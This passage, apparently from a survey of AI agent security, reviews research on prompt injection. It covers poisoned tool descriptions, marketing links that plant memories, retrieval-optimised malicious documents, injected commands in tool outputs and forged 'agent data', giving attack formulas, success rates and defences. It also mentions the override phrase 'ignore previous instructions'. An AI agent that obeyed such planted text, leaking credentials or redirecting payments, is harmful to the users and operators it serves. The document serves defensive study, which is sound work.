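Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons why attacks succeeded so much more often through user messages than through tool feedback. Models may give more weight to what users say, and OpenClaw adds warnings around tool outputs but not around user messages. The two channels are hard to compare, though, because the researchers tended to use different attack techniques in each. Poisoned files and settings usually arrived as tool feedback, while dangerous steps hidden in a list of reasonable ones usually arrived in the user's message.

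Chen and colleagues found a much smaller gap between direct and indirect attacks. Against Claude Code, 26.9% of their direct attacks and 25.2% of their indirect attacks succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable to indirect attacks (55.7%) than to direct ones (47.9%). Their indirect attacks also included malicious tool descriptions and add-on skills, which worked better than text planted in emails or web pages.

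In one of Ma and colleagues' multi-turn cases, the user supplies pieces of a script as routine maintenance snippets and later asks the agent to run the combined script. Ten of the eleven agents ran it and sent credentials to an outside server, and the reply said only "Diagnostics submitted."

It isn't clear who the attacker is in that case. OpenClaw typically runs on the user's own computer, and users gain little by tricking their own assistant into leaking their own passwords. The case makes more sense if the user copied the snippets without understanding them, but Ma and colleagues don't specify this. Some of their test cases have no hostile author. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a workspace, and the agent might delete far more than intended. That is a serious failure, but it isn't an injection if nobody planted anything. The 40.9% rate therefore doesn't measure how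 often a malicious user succeeds, or how often an honest one passes on an attack.

### Honest users who pass on someone else's text

Suppose a user pastes a supplier's email into the invoice assistant and types "please deal with this" above it. Under the intended order of authority, quoted text has no power to give instructions. But if the user doesn't mark where the email begins and ends, the model has to infer the boundaries from the wording. A link that fills in the prompt removes even that clue, because the attacker may have written the entire message, which then carries the user's authority.

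In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using such links for marketing. Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the companies' websites. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the expected request for a summary of the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Some prompts included whole paragraphs of advertising for the assistant to remember.

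A saved note could influence answers long after the visitor had forgotten the button. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant recommends the company from the blog, and the finance chief has no reason to suspect the recommendation.

Every case involved a real business, not a criminal group, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons and are marketed as a way to get websites cited by AI assistants. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do real damage. Many of these sites also have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust what strangers post there, which the companies may not have considered.

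Microsoft counted attempts and gave no success rate, so its report shows that businesses are trying this but not how often it works. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. Since the researchers looked mainly at links in emails, their count may also miss buttons that people only encountered on websites.

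A check on permissions isn't enough to stop the buttons, because users may ask their assistants to remember a source they like, and an assistant that refused every such request would be less useful. One of Microsoft's protections for Copilot separates user instructions from external content, but a prompt that arrives through a link is already where the user's instructions go. The assistant could ask for confirmation before saving anything, which would at least alert the user to the extra instruction. Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead before clicking and to review what their assistant has saved. It lists pasted prompts as another route into an assistant's memory, though all the cases it found used links.

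### Injection or misuse?

Researchers disagree on whether a malicious user's request is a prompt injection. Zhang counts it as one, and so does *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, which includes both direct and indirect instructions in the term. Their reasoning is that the agent acts with the operator's authority, and the user's text gets it to set the operator's instructions aside. The software behind the agent receives the same bad tool call whether the text came from a customer or a web page, so the people who secure that software have little reason to treat the cases differently.

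The argument for calling it misuse is that the user's message is supposed to contain instructions. When a customer asks for a refund and the model grants it against policy, the model has failed to enforce the policy, as a human clerk might under the same pressure. It hasn't mistaken data for a command, because the request did come from the user, so better separation of instructions from data wouldn't help.

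Some classifications partly reflect this view. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) sorts threats by source and victim, and describes users' attacks on models as jailbreaks or hijacking. It also separates malicious users who exploit agents from adversaries who tamper with tool results. *Attacks by Content* (2025) instead uses the method of attack to distinguish users who persuade a model to break its rules from attackers who inject instructions. By that standard, a customer who invents a sad story is persuading the agent, while one who tells it to forget its rules is injecting an instruction. This distinction is hard to apply to the customers in *TACT-Bench*, who may invent a story, claim authority and demand an exception in the same conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues call these tactics social engineering.

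The definition of prompt injection given at the start includes attacks against the operator's wishes, so it covers a customer who talks a shop's agent into breaking the shop's policy. Using one's own agent to attack somebody else is misuse rather than prompt injection, because the agent is doing what its user wants and there may be no separate operator to object. Such misuse may also involve a jailbreak.

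Published success rates often mix misuse with direct prompt injection. Chen and colleagues call their direct tasks both "misuse goals" and direct prompt injections, and some of those tasks turn the agent against other people or systems. Almost every agent refused the same goals when the user stated them plainly, so many of the later successes probably required getting past safety training as well as the operator's rules. An operator who wants to know whether customers can talk an agent into unauthorised refunds would learn more from *TACT-Bench*, where every attack breaks one of the agent's written rules.

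The argument that direct attacks are misuse doesn't fit users who unknowingly pass on someone else's instructions. The "Summarize with AI" prompts arrived in the user's message, but the users had only asked for a summary, and Microsoft classifies the prompts as injections. A threat model that excludes direct attacks as misuse would need an exception for these prompts.

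## What if it sits in the description of a tool?

Suppose the attacker writes an add-on for reading PDF files, and the user of the invoice assistant installs it. The attacker can put instructions for the model in the add-on's description, which is in the context during every task, even those that involve no PDF. The attacker doesn't have to send an email or get anyone to click a link. Researchers call this attack tool poisoning, and it can succeed even if the assistant never runs the tool.

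### How a description reaches the model

Add-ons like this usually come as MCP servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. A user finds a server in a registry (a public catalogue) and copies a few lines of configuration into the host, the application that connects the model to its tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, traced how four hosts, including Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, handle servers after this setup. The host collects the names, descriptions and parameters of the tools from each server and merges them into one list, which the model receives with the rest of its context. The host then makes whatever call the model chooses, without checking whether the choice makes sense. By default the host prompts the user to confirm each call, but it also offers an auto-run mode that skips this confirmation.

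The model cannot check a tool's description against what the tool does. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model sees only the metadata (the name, description and parameters), and that the tool's code is usually invisible to both the model and the host. A tool that claims to extract text from a PDF might also upload the file to a stranger. Running the tool wouldn't reveal the upload, because the model sees only what the tool returns. Comparing the description with the tool's behavior wouldn't catch every attack either, because a poisoned description may describe its own tool accurately and then add a rule about how to use a different one.

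Tool descriptions also stay in the context longer than most injected text. A malicious email enters the context when the agent opens it, whereas a description is there throughout. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Twice Before You Act* that this lets one description influence every later choice of tool.

The attacker needs little access. In the threat model of *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs a server that the user has enabled and writes the metadata of its tools. The attacker can't see the system prompt, the user's request or the responses of other servers, and can't alter anyone else's tools or force anyone to install the server. The attack also requires that the user has enabled another server that does the useful work, and that the host allows the harmful call.

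An attacker might take over a server that people already use instead of publishing a new one. Li and Gao searched 5,659 configuration examples on one registry and found nine access tokens for GitHub, the site that hosts most of the servers' code. Five still worked in July 2025. They also found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register, and another 304 that an attacker could hijack because the owner had renamed an account. Whoever claimed one of those names could publish new tool descriptions while appearing to be the original developer.

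### Making the agent prefer the attacker's tool

When several tools could do a job, the description helps determine which one the agent picks. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, treat this choice as a hidden score. With s for the system prompt, u for the user's message and d for the data the agent has read, the agent picks

t* = argmaxₜ Score(s, u, d, Meta(t))

where Meta(t) is the metadata of tool t. The attacker can change only the metadata of one tool, so the attack is a search for metadata that scores well. A language model writes a batch of candidates, and the attacker tests each one alongside ordinary tools on a set of practice requests. If p is the share of requests for which the agent picks the candidate, and p₀ is the share for the version it was based on, the candidate's value is

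V = p + λ(p − p₀)

The constant λ determines how much credit a candidate gets for improving on its predecessor. The best candidates go into the next round. The attacker needs an agent to practise on but doesn't need the target's weights or system prompt.

Mo and colleagues tested the results in ten simulated settings, such as portfolio management. Each agent had a made-up user profile with 11 kinds of personal information and a system prompt with instructions not to disclose that information. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool. The attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools in the targeted version, but neither in the untargeted version.

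| Model | Targeted | Untargeted | Targeted, through MCP | Untargeted, through MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% | 85.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 88.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% | 81.1% | 20.3% |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% covers only the targeted attacks without MCP. For an attacker who publishes a tool without knowing who will install it, the untargeted rates are a better guide, and they vary widely. But once an agent called the tool, it almost always filled in the tool's parameters for personal details.

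The search added only 4 to 12 percentage points to the success rate of targeted attacks. When Mo and colleagues prompted a language model to write the metadata, with no rounds of testing, these attacks still succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time.

Mo and colleagues' attack meets the definition of prompt injection used here, because the attacker writes tool metadata that gets the agent to hand over data against the operator's instructions. Mo and colleagues say it involves no prompt injection, since the metadata is valid and only makes a tool look attractive, but the definition doesn't require the text to contain a command.

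### Changing how the agent uses a trusted tool

A poisoned description can also make an agent use the user's own tools against them. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The benchmark has 1,348 test cases, although the counts given for its three types of attack add up to 1,497. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, listed in the system prompt alongside the server's real tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model proposed a call to one of the real tools to carry out the instruction in the poisoned description.

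Attacks that changed an argument were the most successful, working 46.7% of the time on average, against 36.7% and 26.7% for the two types that made the agent call a different tool. In the invoice example, the PDF add-on's description would contain a false rule about which account should receive payments. The assistant would still call the payment tool, as the user asked, but with the attacker's account number. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are worse at noticing these attacks because the call still fits the request.

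Across 20 combinations of model and settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% |
| Mistral | 8.3% |

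Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The strongest evidence is that turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against all four Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 percentage points. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one with reasoning on, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

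Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned description. But in 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark doesn't count as a success because such an attack is less stealthy. The success rates therefore understate how often a poisoned description changed what the model did.

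Tests in real hosts gave even higher success rates, but they also show how much the software around the model matters. Zhao and colleagues ran a server with poisoned tool metadata 15 times on each of ten host-model pairs, and the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on average. It always worked against GPT-4o in fast-agent, an open-source host with a one-line system prompt, but never against the same model in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. The prompt doesn't protect every model, though, because the same attack succeeded in Cursor at least 93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also doesn't protect GPT-4o against every attack. Li and Gao used a different poisoned description to make GPT-4o in Cursor misuse the host's built-in tools, and it worked in four of five runs.

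A user may not see any of this. Li and Gao also used a poisoned tool description to change the recipient of an email. Three of the four hosts hid the details of each call by default, so the user learned only that the email had been sent. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and sent the email anyway.

### Adding a call after the task

An attacker who wants information can let the agent finish its work and then have it report what it did. Hu and colleagues write an ordinary run as a series of tool calls t₁ to tₖ followed by the reply r. The attack inserts one more call, to a logging tool on the attacker's server:

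⟨t₁, …, tₖ, r⟩ becomes ⟨t₁, …, tₖ, t_log, r⟩

The extra call is meant to carry the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's reply, none of which the attacker can see at first. With the invoice assistant, the attacker could learn whom the user pays and how much, while the supplier still gets the money and the user gets a correct confirmation.

The researchers first compared four places for the instruction: the tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value and the description. The description worked best on 160 GitHub tasks with GPT-4o. Names and default values also leave little room for explanation, so the later experiments used only descriptions. Those experiments covered 555 requests across five servers. A run counted as a success only if the logging call came after the last legitimate call and just before the reply.

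| Model | GitHub | Mapbox (maps) | PayPal | YFinance (market data) | Playwright (browser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | No valid calls | No valid calls |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 has two gaps because it wrote its tool calls in a format that those servers couldn't accept. It failed the ordinary tasks for the same reason, so the gaps aren't signs of resistance. In the other 18 combinations, the successful logging calls reproduced between 77% and 96% of the four pieces of information correctly.

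In 16 of those 18 combinations, the agent's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so a test that measures only whether the agent did its job would usually miss the attack. The two exceptions were both with GPT-5, whose completion rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 on Mapbox, enough for a user to notice that something was wrong. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they tried only one configuration of each and gave no rates.

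### Why text written for tool outputs fails in a description

An injection that works in a search result may fail in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool outputs, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, the instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. Attacks written for tool descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning on and 14.0% with it off.

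They suggest that position explains the difference. A tool's output is the newest text in the context when the model chooses its next action, so a bare command there stands out. In a description, the same command is one line in a long list, with no indication of when it applies. To be effective, the description has to tie the instruction to something the user is likely to ask for later.

This comparison used a single small model, but results from Hu and colleagues are consistent with it. They adapted two existing injection attacks to tool descriptions and tested them on GPT-4o with the GitHub server. Both succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for their own attack. They also tested how the parts of their attack contributed to its success. A description containing only an instruction to use the logging tool succeeded at most 12.4% of the time. Adding a reason and some pressure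 raised this to 34.3%, and also specifying when to act raised it to 66.8%. An agent that passes a benchmark of attacks in tool outputs may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned descriptions.

Wang and colleagues added two familiar attack phrases to their tool descriptions, but the average success rate rose by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one phrase instead cut the success rate of argument-changing attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%.

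### Changes after approval

The description a user reads before enabling a server may not be the one the agent uses. Hosts fetch the metadata again when they restart or when the user re-enables a server, and Li and Gao found that hosts don't check what has changed. Many local servers also start with a command that downloads the latest release each time. An attacker can publish a harmless PDF reader, wait for people to install it and then release a new description. Security researchers call this a rug pull. It is even easier with a remote server, because the owner can edit the description without anyone downloading anything.

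Zhao and colleagues note that inspecting the source code gives a user no lasting protection if the configuration allows automatic updates. Pinning the version would help with a local server, but the user would then miss security fixes. Some hosts also make later checks hard because they list only the names of enabled servers, not the descriptions of their tools.

### Skills

Agents can also load instructions as skills. A skill is a folder containing a plain-language file, and sometimes scripts, that explains how to do a certain kind of work, such as preparing a tax return. The software typically shows the model each skill's name and a short description, and loads the full file when the model decides it is relevant. The description can therefore influence which skill the model chooses, much as a tool description influences which tool it chooses, and the file can then direct how the model does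 the work.

Skills are harder to police than tool descriptions because they are supposed to contain instructions. A host could in principle treat a tool description only as information about the tool, but users install skills so that the agent will follow them. As with the project instruction files that OpenAI's *Model Spec* discusses, the user has delegated some authority to the file's author, and the question is how far that authority extends. For example, a skill for reading invoices may tell the agent where to look for the total, but it has no authority over where the agent sends the money.

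*MCPTox*, *Attractive Metadata Attack* and *Log-To-Leak* didn't test skills, though Chen and colleagues included malicious ones among the indirect attacks in *DTap*.

### How common are poisoned descriptions?

The success rates above come from older models. The newest model in the main experiments of *Log-To-Leak*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop, is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. *MCPTox* and *Attractive Metadata Attack* used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, which *TACT-Bench* used for direct attacks, so their results don't show how often current agents would follow a poisoned description.

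They also assume that the agent has already loaded one, which seems to have been rare. In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. They ran their own scanner on servers from the four registries that only link to code hosted elsewhere, and found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. If the scan covered all 52,539 servers listed in those four registries, about one in 2,900 had a suspicious description.

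Eighteen could be too high, because a suspicious description isn't necessarily malicious, or too low, because scanners miss many attacks. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and ran two other scanners on them. One flagged only four servers, all for poisoned tool descriptions. The other caught four of the ten servers with poisoned tool metadata. The registry scan also covered only one point in time, so it would have missed any server whose owner planned to change the description later.

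A count of servers doesn't show how many people are exposed, either. One poisoned description in a popular server could reach more agents than 18 in servers that few people install. The count suggests that a randomly chosen server in mid-2025 was very unlikely to carry a poisoned description, but it is weaker evidence about a server that an attacker has promoted or given a name resembling a well-known company's.

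### Honest developers write persuasive descriptions too

Developers want agents to use their tools, so they write descriptions that make the tools sound useful. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't malicious in itself. Mo and colleagues found that words such as "comprehensive" made agents more likely to choose a tool, and an honest developer could discover the same thing by trial and error. Under the owner-authority rule from *METAPI*, the developer of a PDF reader may describe it favourably. The attacker's version is harmful because the tool collects personal data it doesn't need.

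The same rule deals more easily with a description that tries to control other tools, because the maker of a PDF reader has no authority over bank transfers. But some honest descriptions do refer to other tools, such as a payment tool's description that includes an instruction to verify the user's identity with a separate tool first. Shi and colleagues argue that a scanner that rejects every such reference will block legitimate tools and still miss descriptions that influence another tool without naming it.

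Hu and colleagues tested an injection detector on their 100 poisoned tool descriptions and 159 benign ones. It flagged 91 of the poisoned descriptions, but also 136 of the benign ones (85.5%), probably because benign descriptions also contain instructions for agents on when and how to use a tool. A second detector, DataSentinel, missed all 100 poisoned descriptions. GPT-4o, asked to audit the descriptions, marked 11% of them as unsafe, and attacks using the ones it let through succeeded 55.4% of the time.

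### Isolated planning

Shi and colleagues propose Tool-Guard, a defence that checks the agent's proposed action without needing to decide whether a tool's description can be trusted. If something looks wrong, Tool-Guard has the agent plan again with some of the descriptions hidden.

Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools, "Influenced" and "Others", and every tool starts in Others. At each step, the agent plans once for each list, using only that list's tool descriptions, and may answer that no tool on the list is suitable. If both plans produce a call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether it is a plausible next step towards what the user wanted (the alignment check) and whether its arguments come from the user's request or from earlier tool outputs (the suspicion check). The model isn't given the tool descriptions for either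 check, so a poisoned description can't directly influence the result.

Suppose the PDF add-on's description gets the invoice assistant to propose a payment to the attacker's account. The account number appears in neither the user's request nor the invoice, so the suspicion check rejects the call. Tool-Guard then moves the payment tool to the Influenced list, even though that tool's description is not poisoned. On the next attempt, the assistant sees only the payment tool's description when it plans the payment. The PDF add-on, whose description contains the false rule, is on the other list, so the assistant should take the account number from the invoice. The user keeps both tools without anyone having to identify the poisoned description.

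Tool-Guard was tested in AgentDojo with about 40% of the tools poisoned, mostly ones that agents rarely use. Over five repetitions, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 1.5% with GPT-4o and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But agents completed fewer tasks under attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 61.8% to 38.2%, and the two OpenAI models' rates fell by 9 and 14 percentage points.

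Despite the defence's name, the checks do most of the blocking. The researchers removed the isolation and kept only the checks in a test with GPT-4o:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and isolation | 72.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks only | 55.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |

Isolation did not change the attack success rate, but it more than doubled the share of tasks completed under attack, because the agent could retry without the text that had misled it.

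Shi and colleagues also tested Tool-Guard against adaptive attackers who knew the defence, and the strongest raised the success rate to only 2.1%. But this was a fairly easy test because they ran it on GPT-4o-mini, where, without any defence, the original attack succeeded just 10.3% of the time and the strongest adaptive one 15.5%. Because of its extra planning, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

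The main experiments cover only descriptions that influence other tools. A tool whose description gets the agent to prefer it might pass both checks, since it appears to suit the task and its arguments come from the user's own data. An extra logging call also contains genuine data, so the alignment check would have to catch it, and the main experiments don't show how reliably it would. The suspicion check is also weak against an attacker who runs the server, because it accepts arguments that appear in earlier tool outputs. If the PDF add-on returns a false account number in the invoice's text, the check will accept that number.

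## What if it comes back in a tool's output?

The owner of a malicious PDF add-on can make it return a false account number. Most research on tool outputs assumes that the tools aren't malicious. As is usual, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that the agent, its tools and the services behind them all work as designed. In their model, the attacker can only post content that a tool later fetches, such as an email, a web page or a comment on a software project, and can't change the system prompt or the user's message. In the invoice example, the email search returns exactly what is in the mailbox, and one of the messages comes from the attacker.

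### Cheap to write, harder to get read

This kind of access takes almost no effort to get, because mailboxes and comment sections accept text from strangers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), on chatbots that look up documents before answering, gives the examples of a product review and a support ticket that a company adds to its knowledge base. The attacker can plant the text long before anyone asks a question, and one document can affect every user whose query retrieves it. A defence that inspects only users' messages will miss the planted text.

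The agent still has to read the text. Many agents find documents with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software compares the user's query with the stored documents and passes only the closest few to the agent. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this step on 11 document collections, one with 8.8 million documents. Ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text that the attacker hadn't tailored for retrieval. Many earlier experiments skipped this step, for instance by putting the attack in the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email.

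Tailoring the text turned out to be cheap. Chang and colleagues split it into an attack fragment, D_adv, which holds the instructions, and a short trigger fragment, x, whose only purpose is to get the whole text retrieved. For a query q and an embedding model E, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ‖ D_adv))

where ‖ joins the two fragments and sim measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The attacker can't see the other documents or the embedding model's weights, but can send texts to the embedding model and read the resulting numbers. With as few as ten tokens in the trigger, retrieval rates came close to 100% across the 11 collections and eight embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per query. In one test with several cooperating agents, a single email of this kind got GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging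 in to other computers) in over 80% of trials.

The attacker needs to guess the query, since f depends on q. This is easy when many people ask the same question and harder with one person's mailbox. But the invoice assistant searches for the supplier's name, so an attacker who knows which supplier the user buys from could put that name in the subject line.

An agent may also read a malicious page without obeying it. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often malicious pages rank highly in search results and how often models obey them. The attacker controls a page's title, body and metadata, and uses simple tricks such as filling the title with words from the query. Across 300 queries and four kinds of page, between 84.5% and 94.1% of the malicious pages reached the top ten results, depending on the search method. Filtering the results cut this to between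 14% and 16%. The researchers then gave 104 pages that had reached the top five to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, without the filter, and tested two prompts. They confirmed no case in which a model carried out the injected task, though four of the 104 cases were too ambiguous to judge with each prompt.

Such pages may still be harmful. The models had no tools and were only checking scientific claims, which they did badly even without an attack (38% to 52% correct). The researchers also settled on their test for a hijack after seeing some preliminary labels. But the result does show why counting retrieved pages is not a reliable way to count hijacked agents. Most agent benchmarks place the attack where the user's task will lead the agent, so they measure whether the agent obeys the attack but not whether it would otherwise find it.

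### Free text and the fields around it

Tools usually return records with named fields. An email, for example, has an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. Whoever sends the email writes the subject and body, while the mail service fills in the identifier and the sender's address. Choi and colleagues call content that outsiders control untrusted data, and content that the tool or service generates trusted data. The table shows which parts of common outputs fall into each category.

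| Tool output | An outsider writes | The service normally fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Subject and body | Sender's address, message identifier |
| Comment on a software project | Text of the comment | Author's name and role |
| Shared file | File name and contents | File identifier and type |
| Bank transaction | Description | Recipient |
| Shop page with customer reviews | Text of a review | Identifiers of buttons and links |
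| Search result | Page title, body and metadata | Position in the results |

Outsiders still have some influence over the last column. An attacker who sends an email from their own address chooses what the sender field contains. The field is accurate, but it can only show who sent the message, not whether the sender deserves trust. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, note another exception in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the attacker names one external channel, so a field meant to identify a channel holds attacker-written text. A dishonest tool provider can write anything in any field, and so is in the same position as someone who writes a poisoned tool description.

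Lim and colleagues built a defence on the difference between fields and free text. Before a payment or message goes out, ordinary software checks whether the destination came from the user's request or from an identity field that a tool returned, such as an email's sender. With a few exceptions for delegated tasks, it refuses destinations that appeared only in free text. A filter also removes instruction-like text before the agent reads it, and a language model reconsiders some of the refusals. None of the 2,847 attacks using AgentDojo's standard injection text, across three models, sent anything to the attacker's chosen target. Without the defence, the average success rate was 30.5%. They also tested attacks in which the attacker was the real sender of the emails, which puts the attacker's address in a trusted field. Only one of those attacks worked on the undefended agent, so blocking it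 is weak evidence for the defence.

Invoices fit this rule badly. The account number is usually in the body of the email or in an attachment, so a genuine number is free text, just like a forged one. Lim and colleagues found this problem in a task to pay a bill. The language model that reconsiders refusals approved a transfer to the attacker's account unless the filter removed the attacker's text first. The filter's rules cover claims that a payee's account has changed, so it could also remove a supplier's genuine notice of new bank details.

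### Commands in free text

The simplest way to attack an agent through a tool's output is to write an instruction in the output's free text. In April 2026, Zhu, Dong and colleagues tested four versions of this attack on nine open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*. The first version states the attacker's task plainly, and the second tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. The third follows InjecAgent and places the instruction inside realistic content, such as the note on a bank transaction. The fourth obscures the instruction to get it past filters. They combined 16 of AgentDojo's banking tasks with nine attacker goals, which gave 144 cases for each version and 576 for each model.

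The researchers counted a run as hijacked if the injected text led the agent to call the attacker's chosen tool. For hijacked runs, they also recorded whether that call came in the next step and whether the agent's first action after reading the injection differed from its first action in a clean run.

| Model | Hijacked | Malicious call in the next step | First action differed |
|---|---|---|---|
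| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 92.4% | 47.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 100% | 88.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.4% | 98.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.2% | 99.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.0% | 100% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.2% | 95.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.9% | 98.6% | 14.4% |

The wording of the attack made little difference to the weaker models. All four versions succeeded more than 99% of the time against Mistral 7B. Against Qwen3 14B, the most resistant model, success ranged from 68.1% for the InjecAgent version to 93.1% for the obscured one.

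The last two columns look inconsistent, because if nearly every hijacked agent made the malicious call straight away, its first action should have changed more often. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the user's and attacker's tasks may often have required the same tool. In a banking task, for example, both might require a transfer, and comparing tool names would show no change if only the account number differed. If that is the explanation, a monitor that flags unexpected tools would miss more than half of the hijacked runs on every model.

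The agents also wrote little that would alert a monitor. Before making the malicious call, Qwen2.5 14B used words of resistance such as "suspicious" in only 6.2% of hijacked runs and showed no hesitation in 66.1%, though the search covered only set phrases and may have missed doubts worded differently. The models' internal activations were more informative. Small classifiers trained on activations from the point where the tool output arrives caught between 86% and 100% of hijacked runs, depending on the model, while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. However, the training and test runs came from the same banking tasks and the same four attacks, so these figures don't show how well the classifiers would handle a new attack.

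Zhu and colleagues' hijack rates are far higher than others have found on the same tasks. Lim and colleagues measured 18.1% for an undefended Qwen3 8B in AgentDojo's banking domain, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 91.2%, and Hofer and colleagues found that a plain instruction worked on Qwen3-4B in about a fifth of banking trials. The studies used different attack texts, agent software and scoring. Lim and colleagues counted an attack only if it changed something in the simulated bank and the change involved a target the user had never named. Zhu and colleagues counted calls to the attacker's tool and don't describe how they told a hijacked transfer from one the user had asked for. For small open-weight models, published success rates on these banking tasks range from about 20% to about 90%, depending on the attack and how the researchers count successes.

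### Agent data injection

In agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues described in July 2026, the attacker writes data that the model mistakes for trusted data. The attack contains no command, so better training against injected commands wouldn't necessarily stop it.

LLM(I, D) is the model's output, meaning its tool calls and its final answer. I is the instruction, which combines the system prompt and the user's message (s and u in the earlier notation). D is the agent data, split into (D_T, D_U). D_T is trusted data that the tool or the agent generated, and D_U is untrusted data that outsiders can control. D_A is the attacker's text, and D_U ‖ D_A is the untrusted data with that text embedded in it. The sign ≈ means that the outputs on either side are almost the same.

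A successful instruction injection has this effect:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

A successful data injection has this one:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker can write only in untrusted fields. In the first, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In the second, it behaves as if an honest tool had generated the text.

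Suppose the user asks the invoice assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, a request that is part of I. The attacker sends an email from their own address, and the search returns it as one record. The sender field correctly shows the attacker's address and belongs to D_T, while the subject and body belong to D_U. In an instruction injection, D_A would be a sentence in the body telling the assistant to pay the attacker, and the model would act as if the user had asked for this.

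For a data injection, D_A imitates the layout of a search result. The body appears to end early, followed by what looks like a second email from the supplier's address, with an invoice that gives the attacker's account number. The search returned one email from a stranger, but the model interprets it as two, one of them from the supplier. When the model follows the user's request to pay the supplier's latest invoice, it sends the money to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to deceive the mail service about who sent the message.

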